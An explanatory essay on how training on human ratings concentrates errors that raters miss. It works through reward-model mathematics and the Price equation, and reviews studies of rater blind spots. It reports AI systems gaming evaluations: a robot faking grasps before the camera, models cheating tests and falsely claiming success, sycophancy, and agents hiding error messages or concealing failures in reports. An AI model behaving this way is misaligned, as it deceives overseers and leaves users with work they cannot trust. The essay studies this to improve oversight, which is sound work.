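# How optimizing against human raters selects for errors humans fail to notice

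## How does training on human ratings work, and why compare it to natural selection?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Training steers the model away from errors that raters notice but not from errors they overlook, and it rewards a wrong answer when that answer looks better than a right one. The errors that remain should therefore tend to be the ones people are worst at catching. Natural selection works in a similar way when predators eat the prey they spot, leaving the prey they overlook to survive and breed.

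The problem showed up in robotics before developers applied the method widely to language models. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about joint work with DeepMind, describes a system that learned from a person's choices between pairs of short video clips. The system found a scoring rule that best explained those choices, trained to score well under it, and collected more judgments on the pairs it was least certain about. Around 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. In a grasping task, however, the robot put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object, and the people comparing clips rewarded this. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

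### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the training method that OpenAI's InstructGPT model made standard in 2022. Developers begin with a model that has learned to continue text, and train it on good examples until it answers questions instead. The language model at this stage, before RLHF, is called the base policy when treated as a probability distribution over outputs.

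Developers next collect human judgments. Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a twelve-page lease, and developers sample two drafts from the base policy. One reads well but gives the notice period as one month, when the lease says three. The other is clumsy but correct. A rater compares them and marks the one they think is better. Developers repeat this with many prompts and raters.

They then fit a reward model, a program that predicts raters' judgments and scores outputs in their place. It is usually a copy of the language model, altered to produce a single number. The common method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the gap between two scores fixes how often raters prefer one output to the other:

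P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score. Equal scores mean an even split, a one-point lead for A means that raters choose A about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means about 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If raters pick the smooth, wrong summary 73 times in 100, the best fit puts it one point ahead, because the calculation uses only the raters' choices and not the lease itself.

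The reward model also applies the raters' judgment to far more behavior than they looked at. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues behind OpenAI's post, reports that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The reward model scored the rest, repeating any errors it had learned from the raters.

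In the last step, reinforcement learning changes the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Developers do not let it chase the score without limit. The quantity they maximize, averaged over the model's own outputs, is roughly

r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where y is an output, π(y) its probability under the model in training, and π₀(y) its probability under the base policy. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The number β sets the price of moving. With β at 0.1, an output that has become ten times as probable costs 0.23 points of score. A lower β means more optimization pressure, that is, training favors high-scoring outputs more strongly over what the base policy would have produced.

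The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates what developers want. But the penalty doesn't distinguish true outputs from false ones. If the base policy already gets notice periods wrong fairly often, the trained policy isn't penalized for making the same errors just as often.

A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection. The developer samples N outputs for the same prompt, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change unless the developer then trains it on the selected outputs. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the distance from the base policy as log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 0.64 for the best of 4, 1.84 for the best of 16 and 3.17 for the best of 64, so each further step in optimization pressure takes many more samples.

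Best-of-N is easier to reason about than reinforcement learning, and over-optimization affects the two similarly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared them, using a second, "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. Reinforcement learning moved further from the base policy for the same gain, but the relationship between the optimized score and the gold score was similar for both methods. With enough optimization, both made the gold score worse. The KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the base policy.

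### Who or what does the judging in 2026

Human ratings are now one of several sources of feedback. Lambert places RLHF in the part of training that deals with style and hard-to-quantify preferences. Another method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses an automatic check, such as a known answer or a suite of software tests, to determine whether an output is rewarded. Most new work is on this second method. Developers also use AI feedback, in which a language model grades outputs in place of a human rater, sometimes using a rubric written for the specific prompt.

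Training still depends on human judgment, but people now exercise some of it earlier, when they choose how outputs will be scored. People still compare outputs where no test captures what they want. They also decide which AI grader to trust and what belongs in a rubric, and an AI grader that learned from human preferences can pick up the gaps in them. Even when scoring is automatic, a person has to decide that the score is good enough to rely on. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) compares this to a boss who judges an employee mostly by sales volume. The sales numbers are objective, but the boss still decides to rely on them.

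So the argument applies most directly to work that people judge by reading it. When a program is judged by whether it passes tests, the concern is instead errors that the tests miss. There may be fewer of these, since a developer can rerun the tests and add new ones.

### Visible and hidden errors

A visible error is one that the raters usually notice under their working conditions, and a hidden error is one that they usually miss. Whether an error is visible therefore depends on the raters and their conditions as well as on the output. The wrong notice period is hidden from a rater who sees only the two summaries and has ninety seconds, but it would probably become visible if the same rater had the lease, a search function and ten minutes. Similarly, the white lines that OpenAI's researchers drew let people see that the robot hand was in the wrong position, which they had missed before.

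Whether raters notice an error depends on their knowledge as well as their tools. The *Appendices* to Cotra's essay describe a hypothetical model that answers questions for people who believe the Earth is flat. If the model agrees with them, they won't notice the error, although better-informed evaluators could. Detection also depends on effort. Cotra points out that people could in principle catch some kinds of misbehavior but are unlikely to investigate carefully enough to do so.

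A hidden error is neutral if raters would have liked a correct version of the output just as well, and training then puts no pressure on the model to remove it. Training favors a hidden error that makes the output more attractive, such as a confident figure where an honest answer would have admitted doubt.

None of this requires an intent to deceive. OpenAI wrote that its system could produce behavior that tricks the evaluators, but "tricks" describes the behavior's effect. Some hand positions only had to earn approval more often than others, and approval had to make those positions more frequent. The training procedure didn't need any representation of a camera or a viewer. A model that deliberately misled its raters would be a further problem, which the same training might fail to correct, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

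### Outputs as prey

In the comparison with natural selection, outputs are like prey, raters are like predators, and approval is like survival. Sampling from the model produces varied outputs. Raters, or a reward model that predicts their ratings, reject some of these. The training update then plays the role of inheritance, making outputs similar to the approved ones more likely in the next round.

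Biologists distinguish two ways an animal's appearance can deceive a predator. Camouflage keeps an organism from being detected against its background. A moth whose wings match the bark it rests on survives because the bird doesn't notice it. Mimicry makes an observer mistake an organism it has detected for something else. A harmless hoverfly has the yellow and black bands of a wasp, so a bird that sees it takes it for something that stings and leaves it alone. The naturalist Henry Walter Bates, who described this kind of mimicry in Amazonian butterflies in 1862, could not tell some of the mimics from the species they imitated until he had caught them and looked closely. Whether a deception works therefore depends on how closely the observer can inspect it.

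Errors in text could escape a rater in the same two ways. One wrong number in a long table that is otherwise correct is like the moth, because the rater overlooks it. An invented reference with a plausible journal and authors is like the hoverfly, because the rater reads it and mistakes it for a real one. Biology cannot establish that training on ratings preserves these kinds of error; that is a prediction about language models.

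The analogy with natural selection calls for some caution. Raters approve of an output partly because it is good, whereas a bird gains nothing by sparing a moth. RLHF therefore selects for accuracy as well as the appearance of accuracy, and the two go together wherever raters can check the facts. Outputs also do not reproduce. The tendencies of a single model persist, and each update shifts them in a calculated direction rather than by random mutation. The reward model, which plays the predator's role, usually stays fixed while the language model trains against it, so it cannot adapt during that time. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) draws a related analogy between animals' defenses against predators and the effects of AI training, and likewise treats it as structural, with no claim about intent.

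### How the claim developed

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, described the general worry in *What failure looks like* (2019), which contrasts goals that are easy to measure with the goals people actually have. Persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true, and reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime. Trial and error works very well for the first kind of goal because each attempt returns a clear result. It does not work for the second kind unless somebody understands why an action is good. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between the two, with manipulation and deception improving steadily by trial and error. The essay is about companies, governments and whole societies, and raters are only one instance of the problem it describes.

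Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, makes the more specific claim that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors" (point 20). The regularity matters because random mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, average out over enough comparisons, but if nearly all raters miss the wrong notice period, more comparisons only reinforce the wrong preference in the reward model. Yudkowsky also concludes that perfectly maximizing human ratings would kill the people who give them. The claim about raters is plausible without that conclusion, which requires much stronger assumptions about what an AI system can do.

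*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue about Yudkowsky's point, distinguishes systematic error from selection for hidden error. One participant describes an "adverse selection" for outputs that look good but are bad. Feedback discourages the misrepresentations that raters catch and reinforces the ones they miss, so misrepresentation that began by accident may grow more sophisticated. The other participant agrees that this is a real problem, but a different one from Yudkowsky's. The first also considers collecting all the ratings in advance, so that raters never respond to the system's own attempts, but then realizes that the system would learn to exploit the reward model instead.

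Cotra argued that because human judgment has systematic errors, deceitful behavior will sometimes earn more reward than honest behavior, and that a model that understood its own training and could plan would find those cases on purpose. Cotra called this "playing the training game". The scenario deliberately assumes that the developer takes only basic and obvious safety measures. It also assumes that the model can plan, which the selection argument does not require.

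The fullest recent version of this argument is *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In it, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan to hand AI safety research over to AI agents. Much of that research has no clear criterion of success, and human judgment is systematically flawed on some of it. Their historical example of flawed judgment is the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence. They argue that when human approval shapes the agents' work more strongly than it shapes human research, the remaining mistakes are "concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch". They expect this even of agents with no hidden aims, and think continued optimization could make the errors harder to spot over time.

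Bowkis and colleagues argue for this effect but do not measure it. They also suggest that reviewers might miss an agent's errors for a second reason, which is that the errors may be unlike human ones. For instance, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake or to look for it. This second cause does not involve selection, so an overlooked error in a trained model is, by itself, weak evidence for the selection argument. Telling the two causes apart requires comparing the same model before and after training on ratings.

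Most of their examples of current failures are also ones that people can catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Figures like these show that training leaves many visible errors in place, but they are little help in estimating how many hidden errors remain, because people can count only the errors they find.

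One response is to remove the human judge where possible. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (2026) cites the Institute's argument and limits its agents to problems where fixes can be tested on a benchmark. This avoids the reviewer's blind spots to the extent that the benchmark measures the right thing. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be harder to verify once agents also write the benchmarks, because flaws in an AI-made metric would undergo the same selection as any other error.

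## Why does selection by a fallible judge concentrate the errors it misses?

Suppose a base policy answers a prompt correctly 60% of the time, makes a visible error 30% of the time and makes a hidden error 10% of the time. Raters miss the hidden errors, so they approve of those answers as well as the correct ones. The reward model therefore gives both a score of 1 and gives answers with visible errors a score of 0.

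Developers maximize score minus β times the log-ratio of new to old probability. When nothing else constrains the policy, the exact solution multiplies each output's old probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Lower β means more optimization pressure, so we write k for 1/β. With k = 3, the probability of any output that scores 1 rises by a factor of about 20 relative to that of any output that scores 0.

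| | Base policy | Score | Base × exp(3 × score) | Trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 60% | 1 | 12.05 | 84% |
| Visible error | 30% | 0 | 0.30 | 2% |
| Hidden error | 10% | 1 | 2.01 | 14% |

Total errors fall from 40% to 16%, so the training worked by ordinary standards. But hidden errors rise from 25% of all errors to 87%. The raters' miss rate, the share of wrong outputs they accept, therefore also rises from 25% to 87%, even though the raters have not changed. They now approve 98% of all outputs, but only 84% of all outputs are correct. A miss rate measured on the base policy's outputs is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate after training.

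Real errors fall between these extremes. An error that raters pass about half the time might score 0.5, which multiplies its weight by 4.5 instead of 20 or 1. The more often raters catch a kind of error, the more training reduces it, so the errors that remain are mostly the kinds raters catch least.

### Errors that survive and errors that win

In the table, hidden errors and correct answers get the same score. Training multiplies both by the same factor, so there is still one hidden error for every six correct answers, however long training continues. Hidden errors rise from 10% to 14% only because they gain a seventh of the share that visible errors lose, so they can never exceed 14.3%.

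If hidden errors instead score 1.2 because raters find them more attractive than correct answers, their ratio to correct answers grows with selection pressure.

| Pressure (k) | Correct / visible / hidden, if hidden errors score 1 | Correct / visible / hidden, if hidden errors score 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 60 / 30 / 10 |
| 3 | 84 / 2 / 14 | 75 / 2 / 23 |
| 6 | 86 / 0 / 14 | 64 / 0 / 36 |
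| 9 | 86 / 0 / 14 | 50 / 0 / 50 |

When raters score hidden errors only as highly as the truth, more selection pressure never reduces accuracy, though it eventually stops improving it. When raters prefer hidden errors to the truth, the total error rate falls to about 24% near k = 2.3 and then rises. This is a small-scale version of the over-optimization that researchers see with fixed reward models. Reducing the pressure helps only in this second case.

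### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

A serious objection to this argument is that neural networks cope well with bad labels. Researchers have trained networks to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. On that evidence, raters who miss a quarter of errors should do little harm.

But the digit result holds only if the correct label is still more common than any single wrong one. This is usually true when raters make only occasional mistakes. Suppose careful raters would prefer an accurate summary 90% of the time, and one judgment in five is flipped at random. Raters then prefer the accurate summary 74% of the time. Its lead under the Bradley–Terry model shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.0 but doesn't disappear, and more optimization pressure can compensate for the smaller lead. The condition fails when most raters prefer the wrong summary, as in the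 lease example, because the most common label is then wrong.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how random mistakes affect learning when an automatic checker supplies the reward. The outcome depends on J, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The proportion of wrong answers the model gives falls toward zero if J is positive, more slowly when J is small, but wrong answers take over if J is negative. In training runs on Python tasks with artificial noise, performance went from improving to declining at J = 0, as predicted.

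The raters in the worked example accept every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones, so their J is 0.75. If they accepted a different random quarter each time, a wrong answer would score 0.25 on average. The same selection pressure would then cut errors to about 7%, and doubling it would cut them to under 1%. But the raters accept the same quarter every time, so errors fall only to 16%, and J drops to 0.13. More pressure cannot bring errors below 14%.

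Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the distinction by adding flaws to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Moderate random noise mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word, it did lasting damage, and how much depended on the word. Accuracy reached 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% when "Certainly" guaranteed approval and 0.6% when "python" did, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*. The initial error rate predicted harm poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results.

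Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They also found that random noise can do harm, since training collapsed for one Llama model when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though J was still 0.4. Most of the studies don't involve human raters, so they support the distinction between structured and random errors in general but don't show how large the effect is in RLHF.

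Flaws already present in a real test suite may also do less damage than planted ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 Python tasks. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing roughly a hundred extra tests per task. A wrong program that passed the original tests did so every time, so these errors could not average out. In the first model family, about 48% of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were actually wrong. The rest reflected problems in the tests.

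These false approvals did not grow as a share of outputs over 400 training steps, and untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. This looks more like the case where the judge scores missed errors the same as correct answers than the case where it scores them higher. The weak tests also lowered accuracy on new tasks by only about 0.2 percentage points. Results could differ in a longer run with a larger model, or with a judge who, unlike a test suite, responds to confident writing.

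### The general rule

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a result that covers both versions of the worked example. Let g be any feature of an output, such as 1 if it contains a hidden error and 0 if it doesn't. Then

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^(k·r)) / E[e^(k·r)]

where r is the score, and the covariance and the average E both run over the base policy's outputs. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. For the hidden errors that score 1, the covariance is 0.57 and the average is 14.4, which gives the four-point rise in the table. The proof is short: the trained average of g is the base average of g·e^(k·r) divided by E[e^(k·r)], and subtracting the base average of g leaves the covariance.

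The formula has no separate term for truth, which affects training only to the extent that it goes along with a high score.

When pressure is low, the change is approximately k·Cov(g, r), so a behavior becomes more common if outputs that show it score higher on average than outputs that don't. In the worked example, this covariance is 0.03, so the first 0.1 of pressure adds about 0.3 percentage points of hidden errors.

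Errors with a low average score can still become more common at higher pressure, because the exponential gives the highest scores so much weight. Suppose flattering errors usually score 0, but one in a hundred is persuasive enough to score 3, while every other output scores 1. At k = 1, the flattering errors have an average weight of 1.2, against 2.7 for everything else, so they become rarer. At k = 3, the average weights are 82 and 20, so they become more common. A developer who checked only average scores, or tested only at low pressure, would wrongly expect them to become rarer at k = 3 too.

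Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. When no two outputs tie, it changes the mean of g by N·Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of base outputs that score no higher than the one in question. U^(N−1) is the chance that none of the other N − 1 samples beats it. Only the ranking matters, so a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 1. If every hidden error outscored every correct answer, best-of-N would return a hidden error whenever one appeared among the N samples. At a base rate of 10%, that would happen 34% of the time with 4 samples and 81% of the time with 16. Actual score distributions overlap, so the effect should usually be weaker.

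For a yes-or-no feature with base probability p, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average weight between outputs with the feature and outputs without it. If p is zero, the change is also zero, so this kind of selection can't amplify a behavior that the base policy never produces.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a language model normally gives every allowed sequence of words some probability, however tiny. In practice, then, "never" has to mean that no sample of an output turns up for the judge to reward. Best-of-N can return only what the unchanged model happens to produce. Updating the parameters can go further, making the model readily produce a once extremely rare output for many prompts.

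Shapira and colleagues also tested the prediction on sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. As predicted, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those questions as N grew, and less common on the rest, where the corrections scored higher.

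Shapira and colleagues trace this tilt to comparisons between a response that agrees and one that corrects. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, the average log-odds of choosing agreement in those comparisons determines whether agreeing or correcting responses get the higher average score. A few strong preferences for the correction can outweigh many weak ones for agreement, so counting majorities isn't enough. They also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the rise in agreement. The theorem assumes that optimization reaches its exact solution, so it predicts the direction of change in a real training run better than the size.

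### The same equation in biology

George Price published an equation of the same form in 1970, to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

Here z is the trait and w is relative fitness, meaning an individual's contribution to the next generation divided by the population average. The covariance is the effect of selection. The other term covers differences between parents and offspring. Suppose half the moths in a population are pale, and birds leave 40% of the pale ones and 20% of the dark ones alive. The relative fitnesses are 1.33 and 0.67, the covariance is 0.17, and pale moths rise from 50% to 67% of the population.

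The result for language models follows from replacing w with e^(k·r)/E[e^(k·r)] and setting the second term to zero, because reweighting doesn't change the individual outputs. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows that natural selection and many learning algorithms, including gradient descent, can be written in a common form based on Price's equation. Frank also stresses that the equation only describes change. It holds for any population whose proportions shift, so the match is not evidence that language models evolve like moths. The equation does show that the quantity to measure is the covariance between a kind of error and approval.

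The replicator equation, a standard model in evolutionary game theory, describes continuous change. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, state it as

rate of change of p = p·(f − average f)

where p is the share of a type and f its payoff. If pressure k takes the place of time and the score takes the place of payoff, this describes exactly how the reweighted policy changes as k rises. In the worked example the average score starts at 0.7, so visible errors shrink at a rate of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and hidden errors grow at 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Their growth slows as the visible errors disappear, because the average score approaches their own.

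Actual training algorithms depart from this, which affects the forecast. Rad and colleagues studied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the group. With a KL penalty, their model of GRPO gives the replicator equation. Without the penalty, common answers have an additional advantage. Hennes and colleagues found something similar in the ordinary policy gradient, where an action's growth has an extra factor of its own probability, so rare actions spread slowly.

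This matters when a hidden error earns the same reward as the correct answer. Simple reweighting keeps their ratio fixed, but GRPO without the penalty favors whichever of the two was more common at the start. Rad and colleagues derived this for competing correct answers, but the calculation depends only on equal reward, so it should also apply when one of the accepted answers is wrong. Hidden errors would then slowly disappear on prompts where the base policy usually answers correctly, and replace correct answers on prompts where its most common acceptable-looking answer is a popular misconception. None of these experiments tests this prediction about language models.

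Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment*, applies the replicator equation to RLHF as a game between two populations of models, each of which can be aligned or misaligned. When only one response is aligned, the judge prefers it, apart from occasional mistakes. With a neutral judge, both populations become aligned. If the judge strongly favors one population regardless of behavior, Mattsson concludes that one becomes aligned and the other misaligned, but the payoff table in this two-page abstract seems to imply that they cycle endlessly. The model is also a loose fit for hidden errors, because RLHF usually trains one model and the judge here is biased toward a competitor rather than toward a type of mistake.

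### Where training differs from evolution

The reweighting formula treats every prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so a habit that earns approval on one prompt can spread to others. Egashira and colleagues saw a related effect in their arithmetic experiment. When they rewarded the word "python", the model began writing Python-like code and inventing the output instead of just adding the word to its usual working. This happened because the word came with a whole pattern of behavior. Rewarding "certainly" did much less harm because that word usually came with a normal worked solution.

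In RLHF, this could carry a habit of confident guessing from questions raters can't check to questions they can. Corrections on easy questions could also make the model more careful on hard ones. The worked example can't show which effect would be larger. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied training makes a general tendency to reason about reward more likely to win out over habits that earn reward without such reasoning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which should help replace this guesswork.

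Training calculates its updates, whereas mutations are random, but chance still plays a part because each update uses only a few samples. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. If a hidden error has a 10% chance of appearing in each sample, a group of eight samples will not contain it 43% of the time, so whether an update reinforces it depends partly on chance.

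Selection doesn't require a model to represent its judge, but a capable model may do so anyway. If it can predict what the judge will notice, it might produce a new error that the judge will miss, even if that particular error was never rewarded before. It would have learned a general method for finding such errors, and selection could favor that method.

Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for signs of this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of a model from different points in one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning can evidently push a model toward siding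 with its grader, but it doesn't always do so.

### When raters see only part of what happened

The worked example takes as given which errors are visible, but an AI agent can sometimes change this. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that has to install graphics drivers and a software package called CUDA, while a rater sees only a log of the results. The agent can add a short command that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had never attempted it.

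How the rater scores an empty log depends on how likely they think it is to hide a failure. Suppose that a visible failure is worth −1, no attempt is worth 0, and a concealed failure is worth −2. A rater who assigns probability h to a concealed failure values the empty log at −2h, so hiding a failure scores better than showing it whenever h is below one half. If h is 0.1, the rater values a concealed failure at −0.2, when its true value is −2.

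Lang and colleagues call this difference of 1.8 the overestimation error. Underestimation error is the reverse, the amount by which something is better than it looks. They use the two quantities to define two ways that training can go wrong, in each case comparing a policy with the one that would really be best:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy looks better to the rater and has a larger average overestimation error. Suppressing the error message is an example.
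- Overjustification means that the policy has a smaller average underestimation error but is actually worse. The agent might print a long log to prove that an installation succeeded, when the rater would rather not have to read it.

Their everyday example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report on last week's work, leaving the rest for planning. If the student spends the whole hour on the report, the advisor learns more about what the student did, but they have no time left to plan. Making the rater more suspicious isn't a complete solution, because a suspicious rater can reward this kind of excessive reporting.

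Their main theorem says that if RLHF's best policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best to raters, then RLHF's policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. How good a policy looks equals how good it is, plus raters' average overestimation error, minus their average underestimation error. RLHF's policy looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so it must have a larger overestimation error (deceptive inflation), a smaller underestimation error (overjustification) or both.

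The theorem does not establish how often this happens or how much harm it does. It assumes unlimited comparisons, a rater who chooses consistently given their beliefs, a fixed relationship between what happens and what the rater sees, and training that finds the best-looking policy. Lang and colleagues checked the installation example in a small simulation, and the agent switched between hiding errors and showing them exactly where predicted. The problem disappears if the rater knows precisely how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about it, because such a rater would value the empty log correctly.

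## What do human raters fail to notice?

A rater could approve the lease summary with the wrong notice period for any of four reasons. They may not have the lease, so nothing on the screen looks wrong. They may have the lease but not understand the clause. They may be able to understand the clause but never look it up. Or they may read the clause and still trust the summary because it sounds confident. The cause matters because a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, ten more minutes would help a rater who hasn't opened the lease, but not one who doesn't have it.

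Researchers have studied all four causes by having people judge fixed outputs, without training a model on their judgments. These people were mostly crowdworkers, programmers, doctors and teachers, and the researchers often planted the errors. The results are therefore better evidence about which errors readers miss than about how many the raters at any particular AI company miss.

### Errors the rater is never shown

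The agent that Lang and colleagues described suppressed its error messages, so its log contained nothing for a rater to notice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that AI agents can also delete files silently and write reports that conceal failures. A rater who sees only the report can't detect these failures, however carefully they read it.

People can also miss an error that is on record, because an agent produces reasoning, plans, edits and calls to other software faster than a person can read them. Users who have to approve one request after another eventually stop paying attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Their paper argues for better tools and working practices, but doesn't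 estimate how many errors people miss.

### Errors the rater doesn't know enough to see

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience to score teaching videos. A video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, wrongly placed the copying of DNA in a stage called prophase I. DNA is copied before the division begins. All twelve accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one wrote that they didn't know enough to judge. An AI grader caught the mistake. Having twelve raters instead of one didn't help, apparently because none of them knew the biology well enough.

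*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) describes a larger experiment, which used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a user stated the misconception, and crowdworkers chose between a reply that corrected it, with an explanation, and a reply that agreed with it. The agreeing replies were persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 samples. Five people without internet access judged each pair. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. On the hardest ones, Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 scored the false reply higher 45% of the time.

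The crowdworkers had to distinguish good arguments for true claims from good arguments for false ones, on subjects they might not know and couldn't look up. Users, not the crowdworkers, held the misconceptions, so the replies didn't flatter the crowdworkers, and this result doesn't show that people like others to agree with them.

However, lack of knowledge doesn't explain EduPanel's main result. The twelve experts first scored twelve videos on their own, rating ten qualities such as accuracy and pacing from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI grader's scores and reasons. The researchers had secretly changed some of these scores by two points or more. They counted only the 26 changes that a person could recognize as wrong from the video itself.

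The experts caught 44% of the wrong scores, where catching one meant rating their agreement with it at 2 or less out of 5. They also objected to 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught larger errors more often, but still missed nearly half of the four-point errors, the largest possible on a five-point scale. The catch rates were 29% for two-point errors, 41% for three-point errors and 55% for four-point errors.

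These errors were in the AI grader's scores, not in the videos, so the study is most relevant to people who supervise AI graders. The study is also small, and whether a pacing score is wrong is less clear-cut than whether a date is wrong. The experts agreed only moderately when they scored alone, and one researcher, who had seen the AI's comments, made the final decision on the reference scores.

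### Errors the rater doesn't look for

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded 36 people working with an AI coding agent. Each person did two rounds of three short Python tasks. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a visible defect for another and code with a silent defect for the third. Code with a visible defect failed automatic checks and had a comment pointing out the problem, while code with a silent defect passed the checks. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

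In one task, the program had to total each member's charges, and the silent defect made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 10 of the 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). The rate varied a lot by task. Nine of the twelve people who got the refund defect fixed it, but only one in twelve fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes.

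In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), the participant rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high when participants missed the silent defect as when they fixed it. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had found it. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Participants also rated their own checking as more thorough on the tasks where they found the defect.

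Hardly anyone skipped checking altogether. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 attempts got:

- In 6, the participant relied on the compulsory checks alone.
- In 23, they did something extra but generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its code.
- In 5, they tested for a specific problem, but the wrong one.
- In 5, they produced output that exposed the defect and didn't realize what it meant.
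- In 4, they recognized the defect but failed to fix it.
- In 28, they fixed it.

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced any evidence of the defect. Most of these people were active and had the code in front of them, but they were looking in the wrong place. The improvement in the second round fits this account. Participants did extra checks about as often as before, in just over 91% of attempts, but they recognized the defect in 54% of attempts, up from 31%. Between the rounds, they had seen the results of their first three tasks, which may have taught them what to look for. Practice could also explain some of the gain.

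More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. People who called themselves beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are unreliable. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. If this holds up, one correct task is enough to undo the effect of a visible failure, which would matter a great deal where errors are rare.

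The evidence for it is thin, though, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. The 24 tasks came from only 12 people and the 11 tasks from only 6. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.046), although it survived an adjustment for task difficulty. The study's other totals imply 14 fixes across these 35 tasks, not 13, and if the missing fix belongs to the group of 11 tasks, that group's rate doubles to 18%. Over the whole study, participants caught silent defects about as often before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

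### Looking without noticing

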